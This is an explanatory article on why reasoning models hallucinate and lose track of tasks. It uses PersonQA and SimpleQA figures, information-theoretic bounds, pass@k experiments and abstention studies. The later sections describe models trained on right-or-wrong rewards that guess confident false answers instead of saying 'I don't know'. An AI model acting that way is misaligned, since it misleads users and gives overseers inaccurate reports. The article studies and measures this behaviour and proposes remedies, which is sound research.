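# Hallucination and distraction in reasoning models, and their dependence on the base model

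## How a reasoning model is built on a base model, and how its errors are counted

A reasoning model is a large language model given additional training to write out a long chain of thought before its final answer. The model before this training is called the base model. OpenAI previewed one of the first reasoning models, o1, in September 2024, and other developers soon released their own. These models are much better than earlier ones at mathematics and programming, but they also hallucinate, meaning they present false statements of fact as true, and they sometimes lose track of the task. Researchers disagree about how many of these errors come from the base model and how many from the reasoning training or the long chain of thought.

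The disagreement intensified in April 2025 over one table in the system card for o3 and o4-mini, the safety report that accompanies the models (OpenAI, 2025). The table gave results on PersonQA, a set of questions about people with publicly available answers. o1 had an accuracy of 0.47 and a hallucination rate of 0.16, its successor o3 had 0.59 and 0.33, and the smaller o4-mini had 0.36 and 0.48. o3 therefore got more answers right than o1 but hallucinated about twice as often. OpenAI had expected o4-mini to do poorly, since smaller models have less world knowledge. It wrote that o3 "tends to make more claims overall", both true and false, and that the cause needed more research.

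The software developer Willison (2025), in *OpenAI o3 and o4-mini System Card*, wondered whether the rise in the PersonQA hallucination rate from 0.16 to 0.33 deserved the dozens of headlines it got, and noted that OpenAI had apparently published no further details of PersonQA. OpenAI now lists the o3 and o4-mini system as no longer in production. An earlier reasoning model, o1, had hallucinated less than the ordinary chat model GPT-4o, with PersonQA rates of 0.20 and 0.30 respectively in the o1 system card of December 2024 (OpenAI, 2024).

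### From base model to reasoning model

Pretraining produces a base model by adjusting a network's weights to predict the next word across an enormous body of text. The facts the model learns this way are stored in its weights, and researchers call them parametric knowledge. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that pretraining alone produces false statements, even when the text contains no errors. A stranger's birthday, for example, follows no pattern that a model can learn, unlike spelling. Their analysis implies that the hallucination rate after pretraining should be at least the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training text. If 20% of birthdays appear exactly once, a base model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

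Post-training is whatever developers do to a base model after pretraining. The most common kind, instruction tuning, turns a base model into an assistant that follows requests. Comparing a reasoning model with an instruction-tuned one therefore doesn't measure how much the reasoning model differs from the base model, because the instruction-tuned model has already been post-trained.

Chain of thought began as a prompting technique. Users found that asking a model to think step by step, or showing it a few worked examples, made it write out intermediate steps and do better on hard problems. Reasoning training makes a model write out these steps without being prompted. The text it writes before its final answer is called the reasoning trace. The tokens (words or fragments of words) in the trace account for most of a reasoning model's test-time compute, which is the computation it uses while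 answering.

Developers can build a reasoning model in three ways, and the Chinese company DeepSeek used all three for the family of models it describes in *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025).

Reinforcement learning alone is the barest route. DeepSeek took its base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, and gave it a template that asked for reasoning first and an answer second. For each training question the model wrote 16 responses. A program then checked every final answer, by comparing it with the known result or by running code against test cases, and gave a reward for a correct answer and another for sticking to the format. This is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. The algorithm scores each response against the others in its group:

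$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward of response $i$, and $A_i$, its advantage, determines how strongly training makes that response more or less likely. Suppose 4 of the 16 responses are correct and the only reward is for correctness, which is 1 or 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each correct response gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all 16 are wrong, they all get the same reward, so the model learns nothing from the question.

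The resulting model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, went from 15.6% to 77.9% on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, and its traces grew longer during training without any instruction to do so. DeepSeek deliberately left the content of the trace out of the reward, so a false statement in the trace doesn't lower the reward if the final answer is right. R1-Zero also mixed languages and was hard to read, and DeepSeek reported that it performed only modestly at open-domain question answering, which is close to what PersonQA tests.

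The longer method fine-tunes the base model on reasoning traces before reinforcement learning. For DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek collected thousands of examples of readable, conversational reasoning, trained the base model to imitate them, and then applied reinforcement learning. Next, it had the model generate many candidate answers, kept the best, and mixed them with material unrelated to reasoning. It fine-tuned again on this mix, which had about 800,000 samples according to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024). A last round of reinforcement learning added rewards for helpfulness and harmlessness. These rewards came from models that predict preferences, because a program can't check those qualities.

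Distillation trains a smaller model to imitate traces written by a stronger reasoning model, without using reinforcement learning on the smaller model. DeepSeek reported that its distilled models beat the instruction-tuned versions of the same models. The smaller model learns how to reason from the stronger one, but most of its facts still come from its own pretraining.

### Models with a reasoning switch

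If R1 makes more factual errors than DeepSeek-V3-Base, the cause could be the longer trace, the new weights, or a change in how often the model attempts an answer at all. We can't separate these causes by comparing the two models. Hybrid models help with part of this problem, because a user can switch reasoning on and off in the same model.

The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes how the Qwen team at Alibaba built a model that can answer with or without a reasoning trace. After the reasoning training, the team fine-tuned the model on a mixture of examples with and without traces. A flag in the prompt selected the mode, and the examples without reasoning kept an empty thinking block in place of the trace. Only the largest Qwen3 models went through this stage. The smaller ones learned both modes by imitating the large ones, according to *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (2026).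 The Qwen team also found that it could stop a trace partway and have the model answer from incomplete reasoning, although it had not explicitly trained the model to do this. Experimenters can therefore vary the length of the trace by setting a thinking budget.

Comparing the two modes is useful for studying hallucination because the weights are the same in both. The model has the same parametric knowledge either way, so a difference in errors can't come from a difference in stored facts. This is the cleanest comparison available, but it isolates only the effect of the reasoning trace. Even with reasoning off, Qwen3 has been through all of the reasoning training, so it is not the base model.

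The method of switching reasoning off also affects accuracy. *S1Arena-MM* (2026), a test of models that take images and video as well as text, compared the official off setting with a prompt that leaves reasoning on but cuts the thought to zero tokens. Neither produces any reasoning, but Qwen3.8-27B and models from the Gemma 4 and DiffusionGemma families were 2.0 to 6.4 points less accurate on images and video with the zero-token prompt than with the official setting. A gap of a few points between "on" and "off" could therefore come from the prompt format. Some pairs that look like one model with reasoning on and off are actually two different models. For example, OpenAI's system card *GPT-5* lists a fast model, gpt-5-main, and a separate gpt-5-thinking.

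### Counting the errors

Kalai and colleagues define hallucinations as plausible falsehoods, and distinguish those that contradict the prompt from those that contradict the training data or the outside world. When they asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered "2" or "3" across ten trials, which is an error of the first kind. PersonQA tests for the second kind with closed-book questions, which the model has to answer without documents or a search engine.

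A response to such a question can be right, wrong, or an abstention, such as "I don't know". Write $C$, $W$ and $A$ for the number of each. Two measures of error are then in common use:

$$\text{hallucination ratio} = \frac{W}{C+W+A} \qquad \text{error rate among attempts} = \frac{W}{C+W}$$

The error rate over all questions and the error rate over attempted questions can give very different impressions of the same model. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) introduced SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions selected to be hard for GPT-4. GPT-4o-mini answered 90.5% of them wrongly, and the reasoning model o1-mini 63.4%. The difference came from abstention, since o1-mini abstained on 28.5% of the questions and GPT-4o-mini on only 0.9%. Among attempted questions, the error rates were close, at 88.7% for o1-mini and 91.3% for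 GPT-4o-mini. OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* suggests that o1-mini may use its reasoning to recognise when it doesn't know an answer. That would be a real gain, although o1-mini answered slightly fewer questions correctly than GPT-4o-mini (8.1% against 8.6%).

The o3 card doesn't define the denominator of the PersonQA hallucination rate. It describes the test as measuring accuracy "on attempted answers", which suggests a share of attempts, but then accuracy and hallucination rate would add up to 1, and for o1 they add up to 0.63. On SimpleQA, the rate is a hallucination ratio, with errors counted as a share of all questions. The o1 card gives o1-mini a SimpleQA hallucination rate of 0.60, close to the 63.4% of all questions that Wei and colleagues found it answered wrongly and far from the 88.7% of attempts. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) also equates the hallucination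 rate on SimpleQA with the error share, which adds up to 100% with right answers and abstentions. The PersonQA rate is probably a hallucination ratio too, but this is an inference from OpenAI reporting both rates in the same table under the same label.

On that reading, simple arithmetic gives the last two columns below.

| PersonQA | Correct | Wrong | No answer | Error rate among attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
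| GPT-4o (December 2024) | 50% | 30% | 20% | 38% |
| o1 (December 2024) | 55% | 20% | 25% | 27% |
| o1 (April 2025) | 47% | 16% | 37% | 25% |
| o3 (April 2025) | 59% | 33% | 8% | 36% |
| o4-mini (April 2025) | 36% | 48% | 16% | 57% |

OpenAI is right that o3 makes more claims. It attempted 92% of the questions, while o1 attempted 63%. But if o3 had kept o1's error rate over all those attempts, it would have been wrong on about 23% of the questions, and it was wrong on 33%. Answering more often therefore accounts for roughly 7 points of the 17-point rise from 16% to 33%, and a higher error rate when o3 did answer accounts for the other 10. The error rate among attempts rose even if the guess about the denominator is wrong. If OpenAI's figures were already shares of attempts, that rate would have risen from 16% to 33%, which is a larger increase than the one calculated here.

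It is harder to say why the error rate rose. The questions o1 declined were presumably the ones it was least likely to get right. A model that guesses at those questions will get a larger share of its attempts wrong, even if it does as well as o1 on the questions o1 answered. OpenAI published only totals, which aren't enough to distinguish reckless guessing from worse recall.

On the questions it attempted, o3 was about as unreliable as GPT-4o, a chat model that came before any of the reasoning models. The April figures show that reliability fell relative to o1, but they don't show that reasoning models in general hallucinate more than ordinary ones.

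These numbers also change over time for the same model. Both of o1's scores changed between the two cards, and OpenAI says that it tests the latest version of a live model each time. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (August 2025) gives o4-mini an accuracy of 0.356 and a hallucination rate of 0.361. Its accuracy was unchanged since April, but its hallucination rate had dropped by a quarter. Subtracting both figures from 1 gives an abstention rate of 28%, up from 16%.

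Other researchers define "hallucination rate" differently. *MedMemoryBench* (2026), a test of memory in medical assistants, divides the number of wrong answers by the number of all questions the model didn't answer correctly, including those it declined to answer. By that measure, o3 would score 80% on PersonQA, o4-mini 75% and o1 30%, making o3 the worst of the three. Long answers can be measured by the share of claims that are hallucinated or by the share of answers with at least one hallucinated claim. *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (2026) reports both. The two rates can differ widely. If each claim has an independent 2% chance of being false, an answer with 20 claims has a 33% chance of containing at least one false claim.

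Another measure, pass@k, is the probability that at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct. If each sample is independently correct with probability $p$, then pass@k is $1-(1-p)^k$, so a model that is right 10% of the time reaches 65% at $k=10$. Researchers use pass@k to test whether a base model could already produce the answers that a reasoning model gives on its first attempt. On factual questions, a high pass@k can result from guessing rather than knowledge. For example, a program that picks birthdays at random has a pass@365 of about 63%.

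### Three kinds of distraction

Distraction has no standard score comparable to these, and the word covers three different failures.

Irrelevant information in a prompt, called a distractor, can mislead a model. For example, if someone asks how long a train journey takes and mentions the ticket price, the model may use the price in its calculation. Distractors can cause errors in short answers as easily as in long ones.

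A model can also wander within its own trace when nothing is wrong with the prompt, and in extreme cases it never stops. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes this in the reasoning versions of two small models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3.5-4B. On a noticeable fraction of prompts, they reasoned indefinitely and never gave an answer, which made a limit of 32,000 tokens necessary. Larger models in the same families stopped much more reliably. The report suggests that the smallest models may have had too little reinforcement learning on their own outputs, but it offers no definitive explanation. Since the small models differ from the large ones in both their base and their training, the observation doesn't show which is responsible.

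Finally, a model can stop following an instruction. For example, a user asks for a reply in French, but the model reasons in English for several pages and then replies in English. The reply may still be factually correct. Both this error and wandering are forms of drift, in which a trace moves away from what the prompt asked for. A model that answers immediately can also ignore an instruction, but a long trace puts far more text between the instruction and the answer.

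There are three main views of where the errors come from. The first is that reasoning is limited by what the base model knows, so a trace can combine and cross-check facts but can't supply one that pretraining never stored. The second is that reasoning training adds errors, for example because the model is rewarded for correct answers but not for abstaining. On this view, the choice of training route should affect factual accuracy. The third is that reasoning recovers facts that a short answer misses, because the weights store more than the model can produce in its first few words.

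## The view that reasoning cannot exceed what the base model knows

The argument for this view is that a model answering a closed-book question has only the question and its own weights to work with, and writing a longer trace changes neither. A reasoning model would therefore inherit its factual gaps from the base model, and reasoning training would mainly change how well it uses what it already knows.

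### Why base models get facts wrong

Kalai and colleagues, at OpenAI and Georgia Tech, derive their bound on base-model errors by comparing writing statements with grading them. A language model gives every statement a probability, so it can also serve as a grader that accepts only statements whose probability is above some threshold. Suppose we test this grader on statements that are half true and half randomly chosen false ones. The proof shows that when the same model writes, its error rate is at least about twice the grader's misclassification rate. A grader that can't tell true birthdays from false ones gets nearly half of the test wrong, so the model should get nearly all of those birthdays wrong when it writes. The argument doesn't depend on the network's architecture or on next-word prediction. It assumes error-free training text, so real text should raise the error rate.

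The result for birthdays needs a definition. A fact is arbitrary if every possible answer is equally likely to be the correct one and the answers to other questions give no clue to it. Let $N$ be the number of training examples, and let the singleton rate $s$ be the number of questions that the training text answers exactly once, divided by $N$. Then, with at least 99% probability,

$$\text{error rate} \geq s - \frac{2}{w} - \frac{6\ln N + 35}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

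Here $w$ is the smallest number of wrong answers for any question, which is 364 if all the questions are about birthdays, and $\delta$ measures miscalibration. With a billion examples, the second and third terms each subtract about half a percentage point, so a singleton rate of 20% implies an error rate of at least about 19% minus $\delta$. With only a million examples, the third term alone subtracts 12 percentage points. The bound is close to the best possible, because Kalai and colleagues also describe a calibrated algorithm whose error rate is at most slightly above the singleton rate.

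Facts the model saw once help predict its errors, even though it could have memorised them, because their share of the training examples indicates how many facts it never saw. Alan Turing estimated the probability of unseen events as the share of a sample that appears exactly once. If a fifth of the birthday examples appear only once, about a fifth of future birthday questions will probably concern people whose birthdays weren't in the training text.

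Reasoning training can change the term $\delta$, which is the gap between how often the model writes statements to which it gives more than the threshold probability and how often those statements occur in the training distribution. Pretraining pushes $\delta$ towards zero, since any gap means that rescaling the probabilities would reduce the training loss. A model that is not calibrated can escape the bound. For example, a program with a database of answers that replies "I don't know" to every other question never hallucinates. Kalai and colleagues therefore conclude that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models. A reasoning model still lacks the facts that its base model lacks, but it doesn't have to make false statements about them.

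*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) gave an earlier version of the bound that left out questions and abstentions. *Innovation* (2026) separates that paper's claim that a calibrated model must hallucinate at all from its claim that the hallucination rate is roughly the probability of everything the model hasn't seen. The most general form of the bound on the rate becomes vacuous once the corpus is large relative to the number of unseen statements, and Kalai and Vempala needed a further regularity assumption to avoid this. They also found no statistical reason for pretraining to cause hallucinations about facts that tend to appear more than once, or about systematic facts such as arithmetic. This exemption matters here because most experiments on what reasoning training adds use mathematics.

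### Why a longer trace cannot add a missing fact

Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, borrow the definition of an arbitrary fact and ask what a trained model gains from more test-time compute. They describe the process as a chain:

$$A \to \theta \to T \to R$$

$A$ is the correct answer, $\theta$ the trained model, $T$ the transcript of all queries to the model and its responses, and $R$ the final answer. The correct answer can influence the model through the training text. The model's weights and the question then produce the transcript, and the transcript produces the final answer. No step after training looks up the true birthday.

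Information theory has a standard result for such chains, the data-processing inequality. Write $I(X;Y)$ for the mutual information between $X$ and $Y$, which is how much learning one of them reduces uncertainty about the other. Theorem 1 of the paper states that, for any given question,

$$I(A;R) \leq I(A;T) \leq I(A;\theta)$$

The right-hand side doesn't involve the transcript, so the ceiling is the same whether the transcript has ten tokens or ten million. The theorem also covers majority votes over many samples and methods that inspect the probabilities the model gives to candidate answers. It doesn't cover a model with a search engine, because search results can carry information about $A$ that the weights lack.

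An inequality known as Fano's converts this ceiling on information into a floor on errors. If all $m$ possible answers are equally likely,

$$\text{error rate} \geq \frac{\ln m - \ln 2 - I(A;\theta)}{\ln m}$$

For a birthday, $m$ is 365 and $\ln m$ is 5.90 nats (units of information based on natural logarithms). Since $\ln 2$ is 0.69, a model with no information about the date must be wrong at least $(5.90 - 0.69)/5.90$, or 88%, of the time. With 2 nats of information, the minimum error rate falls to $(5.90 - 2 - 0.69)/5.90$, or 54%.

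Both figures are generous to the model. Simple arithmetic gives the error rate of the best possible guess in three cases.

| What the model holds about birthdays | Information | Fano floor | Error of the best guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 nats | 88% | 99.7% |
| A seven-week window for every person | 2 nats | 54% | 98% |
| The exact date for about a third of people, nothing for the rest | 2 nats | 54% | 66% |

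The gap in the first row comes from a shortcut in the proof, which replaces the uncertainty about whether the answer is right with its largest possible value, $\ln 2$. That value is correct only for a model that is right half the time. The other two rows show a more basic limitation, which is that the bound has to hold for any 2 nats of information, even though some information is far more useful for answering.

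The floor is also lower when the answers are easier to guess. Zhao and colleagues give a version for unequal probabilities, in which the entropy of the answer, a measure of its unpredictability, replaces $\ln m$ in the numerator. Suppose a question has 100 possible answers, one of which is right 90% of the time, while the other 99 are equally likely. The floor for a model with no information is then 2%. Such a model would be wrong 10% of the time if it always gave the most common answer.

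Abstentions count as errors in these bounds, so the minimum number of hallucinations depends on how often the model answers. A model with no information about birthdays must hallucinate on at least 88% of the questions if it answers all of them, but the minimum falls to 38% of all the questions if it answers only half. Its hallucination ratio can therefore change a great deal while its knowledge stays the same.

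This theorem does not by itself support the view, because the model $\theta$ in the chain is the reasoning model, not the base model. Extending the chain back to the base model requires assuming that reasoning training carries no information about the fact in question. This assumption seems safe for RLVR on mathematics, since the reward for a correct integral doesn't depend on unrelated facts such as a person's birthday. It is not safe if developers reward correct answers to factual questions, or if they distil from a stronger model whose traces mention facts that the smaller one lacks. DeepSeek-R1's fine-tuning data included material unrelated to reasoning, so even its developer's main recipe may not meet the condition.

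### Questions limited by information and questions limited by computation

Zhao and colleagues call a question information-limited if the model holds too little information about the answer, and compute-limited if it holds enough but fails to extract or use it. In their account, more reasoning can help only with compute-limited questions.

Counting the Ds in "DEEPSEEK", which DeepSeek-V3 got wrong, is a good example of a compute-limited question. Kalai and colleagues report that DeepSeek-R1, built on the same base model, reliably gets such counts right. The task is difficult because the model receives the word in chunks such as "D", "EEP", "SEE" and "K" instead of single letters. R1 spells the word out in its trace and checks each letter. The model already had the information it needed to do this, but a short answer left no room for these steps.

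Many factual questions require both recall and reasoning. One question in FRAMES, a benchmark of questions that combine several facts, asks which Pink Floyd album came out in the year Pablo Picasso died. A model that has stored 1973 as the year of Picasso's death and *The Dark Side of the Moon* as a 1973 album may fail to connect the two facts in a short answer but connect them in a reasoning trace. If it never stored the year of Picasso's death, the trace lacks a fact it needs to make the connection. Access to documents can supply such missing facts. Zhao and colleagues found that more reasoning made GPT-5 mini more accurate on hard research questions only when it could search.

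It is hard to tell in advance which kind a question is, because the theorem gives no way to measure how much a real model's weights hold about a particular fact. In practice, researchers infer this from whether reasoning helped. For example, Zhao and colleagues found that reasoning didn't raise the accuracy of two Qwen3 models on SimpleQA, and suggest that the models may lack the information. That explanation is plausible, but it was made after the result was known, and the models could also have held the facts but searched for them badly.

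### What reinforcement learning changes in mathematics

The experimental half of the case concerns RLVR. If this training mostly redirects a base model, the base model should already be able to produce the trained model's solutions, only less often. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this with pass@k in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. Their mathematics experiments compared base models (Qwen2.5 at 7 to 32 billion parameters, and LLaMA-3.1-8B) with versions that had gone straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning.

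The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them on every benchmark as the number of attempts rose into the tens or hundreds. At 128 attempts, the largest base model solved about 9 percentage points more of the Minerva benchmark than its trained counterpart. In one training run, the share of training problems solved in a single attempt (pass@1) rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved within 256 attempts (pass@256) fell. On the 2024 AIME, the base model could also solve nearly every problem that the trained model could.

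Yue and colleagues also measured how likely the base model was to produce the trained model's solutions, and found them among its more probable responses. This evidence is limited because it comes from two AIME problems with 16 responses each. The pass@k curves are much stronger evidence, and their pattern holds across model families and six reinforcement learning algorithms. The same pattern appeared in code and visual reasoning, but the starting models there had already been through instruction tuning or distillation, so those results are weaker evidence about base models.

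DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which learned from DeepSeek-R1's reasoning traces, beat its base model at every number of attempts. The claim that the base model sets the limit therefore applies to reinforcement learning, not to distillation from a stronger model.

*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) describes a smaller test with the same outcome. The test used 29 school-level word problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B got wrong when it always chose its most likely next token, but got right after reinforcement learning. With up to 64 random samples per problem, the base model solved all 29. However, these problems were not very hard for the base model, since a single sample was right 23.5% of the time.

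A fair objection to pass@k is that a model can score well by lucky guessing. In *Beyond Pass@k*, Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues (2025) describe a set of probability problems whose answers take only 30 different values, so 128 blind guesses include the right one about 99% of the time. They propose counting the problems that a model gets right in at least a fixed share of its attempts. They tested an instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-7B before and after standard reinforcement learning, on five kinds of mathematics problem that differed from the training problems. On average, the share of problems solved in at least 80% of attempts rose from 1.1% to 12.0% with training. The share solved in at least 20% of attempts rose from 14.9% to 22.7%. The starting model still scores higher on pass@k with enough attempts.

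Guessing can't explain all of the results from Yue and colleagues. They read the base model's solutions to the hardest grade-school problems it had solved, and found a valid chain of reasoning for 24 out of 25. In programming tasks, a lucky guess is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests. So the base models seem to contain most of the solutions. The objection still matters because "contain" can mean one success in several hundred attempts, and a user who asks once won't see it.

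### Getting reasoning out of a base model without training it

If the base model can already produce the solutions, a better way of sampling might find them. *Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) tests this with a method called power sampling. A base model assigns a probability $p$ to every complete response. Power sampling draws responses in proportion to $p^\alpha$, with $\alpha = 4$ in the main experiments, which strongly favors the responses that were already most likely.

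Power sampling differs from lowering the temperature, which sharpens the choice of each next token separately. Suppose one opening leads to a single solution with probability 40%, and another leads to three different solutions with probability 20% each. With $\alpha = 2$, lowering the temperature weights the openings by $0.4^2 = 0.16$ and $0.6^2 = 0.36$, which favours the second. Power sampling weights them by $0.4^2 = 0.16$ and $3 \times 0.2^2 = 0.12$, which favours the first, the one that leads to the most probable solution. Exact power sampling would require summing over every possible continuation, so the algorithm approximates it by repeatedly rewriting parts of a response and tending to keep rewrites that are more probable under the model.

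On the 500 competition problems of MATH500, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 49.6% with ordinary sampling, 74.8% with power sampling and 78.5% after reinforcement learning. Sampling at a low temperature alone scored 69.0%, so about two thirds of the apparent gain from training came from making the sampling less random. Power sampling generates nearly nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling, by Karan and Du's estimate, but it uses no new data and no rewards.

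The result doesn't extend to harder problems. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, ran power sampling on AIME problems and found no consistent gain over ordinary sampling for two Qwen3 base models. They then intervened more directly, running Qwen3-4B-Base alongside a version they had trained with reinforcement learning and comparing the two models' top choices for each next token. The base model wrote the text, but wherever the top choices differed, they used the trained model's token and let the base model continue from there.

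The trained model supplied only about 4% of the tokens, enough to recover 90.5% of its gain in pass@1 on 120 AIME problems (95% confidence interval 77% to 109%).

| Who chooses the tokens | pass@1 | pass@16 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.00% | 30.00% |
| Base model, with "Wait" inserted by a fixed rule | 4.48% | 20.83% |
| Base model, made to begin with "Alright" | 13.23% | 35.00% |
| The same opening, with the base model's own top choice wherever the two differ | 14.74% | 36.67% |
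| Base model, with the trained model's choice wherever the two differ | 18.44% | 43.33% |
| Trained model | 19.32% | 40.00% |

The trained model usually begins with "Alright", and this word accounts for about a third of the gain. The later replacements contribute more. A few of them are words such as "Wait", but three quarters are ordinary changes of wording. Inserting "Wait" by rule made the base model worse, so the gain depends on which tokens change and where.

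The 4% figure understates the effect of training. Responses in this experiment averaged 6,217 tokens, so 4% is about 250 replacements in each. The base model continues from the text that includes these replacements, so each one affects everything after it. In one successful response, the trained model supplied "Wait" after the text reached a total of 809, and the response then checked whether it had counted anything twice. The responses were also almost twice as long as the base model's own, which averaged 3,248 tokens, even though the base model wrote 96% of the tokens.

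With 256 attempts per problem, the base model solved 61.6% and the trained model 61.4%, which reproduces the pattern Yue and colleagues found. The combination of the two solved 67.5%. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 blind guesses would include the right one only about 23% of the time, and guessing alone can't explain scores this high. Zhang and colleagues don't claim that training created solutions the base model could never have written. Their method needs both models running at every step, and a finite number of samples can't include everything a model might write.

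### From mathematics to facts

None of these experiments on reinforcement learning or sampling tested closed-book recall of facts, and it isn't obvious that their results carry over to it. In mathematics, the question determines the answer, so a model that knows the rules can work out a sum it has never seen, whereas it can't work out a stranger's birthday. Theorem 1 places no limit on the model when a mathematics problem is fully stated, because no uncertainty about the answer is left for stored information to remove. If the model fails on such a problem, it lacks computation or skill. The theorem applies to factual recall and the pass@k results to mathematics, so they lead to similar conclusions for different reasons, and neither proves the other.

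The mathematics results give some indirect support. RLVR directly rewards correct answers to mathematics problems, so if it mostly makes existing solutions more likely even there, it would be surprising if it added facts that it never rewards. Repeating the test on facts is harder, because many factual questions have few plausible answers and no chain of reasoning to check for lucky guesses. Even so, pass@k gains on factual recall are central to the third view.

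The finding about borrowed tokens may transfer better than the finding about limits. When a model is asked for someone's birthday, whether it answers "I don't know" or gives a date can depend on one token. Training that changes this choice, such as by rewarding guesses, could sharply raise the hallucination ratio without changing any stored facts. Training can therefore determine how often a model answers wrongly even if the base model limits what it can answer correctly.

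Some researchers reject the limit even for mathematics. Liu, Diao and colleagues argue in *ProRL* (2025) that prolonged reinforcement learning expands what a model can solve. Dragoi and colleagues summarise the follow-up work as showing that the range of solvable problems can expand or shrink depending on the domain. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* attributes a modest gain in real reasoning to sustained training, and a much larger effect to learning the expected answer format. Yue and colleagues themselves leave open whether a model trained for longer could eventually overtake its base model. This objection is serious for mathematics, where a model can discover a method by trial and error. It is much weaker for arbitrary facts, because more practice at mathematics gives a model no new evidence about people's birth dates.

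For facts, the most important reply is that even if the ceiling holds, short answers may fall below it. Suppose a model's weights hold enough to answer half of a set of questions, but its short answers get only 30% right. Reasoning could then add 20 points without contradicting Theorem 1. Karan and Du's sampling experiments show such a gap in mathematics, where the same weights scored 49.6% or 74.8% depending on the sampling method. A gap may also exist for facts, since Zhao and colleagues found that turning reasoning on made most of the models they tested more accurate, although reasoning for longer added little more.

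## The view that training for reasoning adds errors of its own

Researchers who blame reasoning training for hallucinations argue that it encourages models to make something up when they lack a fact, because it rewards right answers and gives nothing for "I don't know". Some also argue that it makes models worse at recalling facts still stored in their weights.

### Why guessing pays

Most tests give one point for a right answer and zero for anything else. If a model's best guess has probability $p$ of being right, guessing earns $p$ points on average and abstaining earns none, so guessing is better whenever $p$ is above zero. Even guessing a birthday at random, which is right once in 365 tries, scores higher on average than answering "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues checked ten popular benchmarks and found that nine score answers this way. The tenth, WildBench, uses a scale from 1 to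 10, but may still give "I don't know" a lower score than a fair answer that contains a hallucination.

Their remedy is to state a confidence threshold $t$ in the prompt and subtract $t/(1-t)$ points for each wrong answer. An abstention still scores zero, so the average score for answering is

$$p - (1-p)\frac{t}{1-t} = \frac{p-t}{1-t}$$

which is positive only if $p$ is greater than $t$. For $t = 0.75$ the penalty is 3 points (the paper prints 2, but its formula gives 3). A model that is 60% sure of its answer then loses 0.6 points on average by giving it, and one that is 90% sure gains 0.6. Ordinary scoring is the special case $t = 0$.

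OpenAI illustrates the effect of guessing with the SimpleQA scores of two reasoning models.

| SimpleQA | Abstained | Right | Wrong | Points per 100 questions at $t = 0.75$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 1% | 24% | 75% | −201 |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 52% | 22% | 26% | −56 |

The last column is simple arithmetic. The older o4-mini is 2 points more accurate, but a penalty of only 0.05 points per wrong answer would put it behind, because it gave about 25 extra wrong answers for each extra right one. At $t = 0.75$ both models would have scored higher by abstaining on every question. Both write long reasoning traces, so reasoning alone doesn't make a model guess. The comparison doesn't show what does, because the two models may differ in their base as well as in their training.

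Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards typically uses the same scoring as these tests. Suppose that in the training step described earlier, where a model writes 16 responses to each question, ten responses say "I don't know", five guess wrongly and one guesses correctly. The correct guess gets an advantage of about +3.9, and the other 15 responses get −0.26 each. Training therefore discourages "I don't know" as much as a false answer. The six guesses average +0.43, so on balance training makes guessing more likely.

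Stating the threshold in the prompt may not be enough to change this behaviour. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026, *Nature*) revises the argument and gives 1 point for a right answer, $t$ for an abstention and 0 for an error, which is the earlier rule on a different scale. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) reports that four frontier models abstained more as $t$ rose, but at thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9 all of them scored less than they would have by always abstaining.

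Moon gave the same rule to 12 versions of small open models from different stages of post-training. At a threshold of $t = 0.75$, adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that line, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered the rate by only 0.8 points, so the explicit option to abstain affected the models far more than the threshold did. Any comparison of abstention before and after reasoning training therefore has to use the same prompt for both models, since one line of text can have a larger effect than the training.

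### Abstention after training on mathematics

Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) measured this loss of abstention directly in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*. They trained four small models, two base and two instruction-tuned, with reinforcement learning on about 40,000 competition problems. Before and after training, they tested the models on unanswerable questions, always instructing them to reply "I don't know" if they didn't know. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's abstention rate on unanswerable word problems fell from 30% to 8%. All four models abstained less after training, and most ended below 10%.

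The fall in abstention is consistent, but it started from a low level. Before training, the models' average abstention rates on these unanswerable questions were between 0 and 20%, so they already answered most of them.

Shi and colleagues then replaced a tenth of the training problems with unanswerable ones, for which only "I don't know" earned the reward. They had OpenAI's o3-mini create these by altering ordinary problems. In one problem, someone erases a number from a list of consecutive integers, and the solver has to identify it from the average of the others. The altered version omits the list's first number. After standard training, a model assumed the list had 18 numbers and answered 37. After the mixed training, the same model worked out that many lists fit the description and wrote "I don't know".

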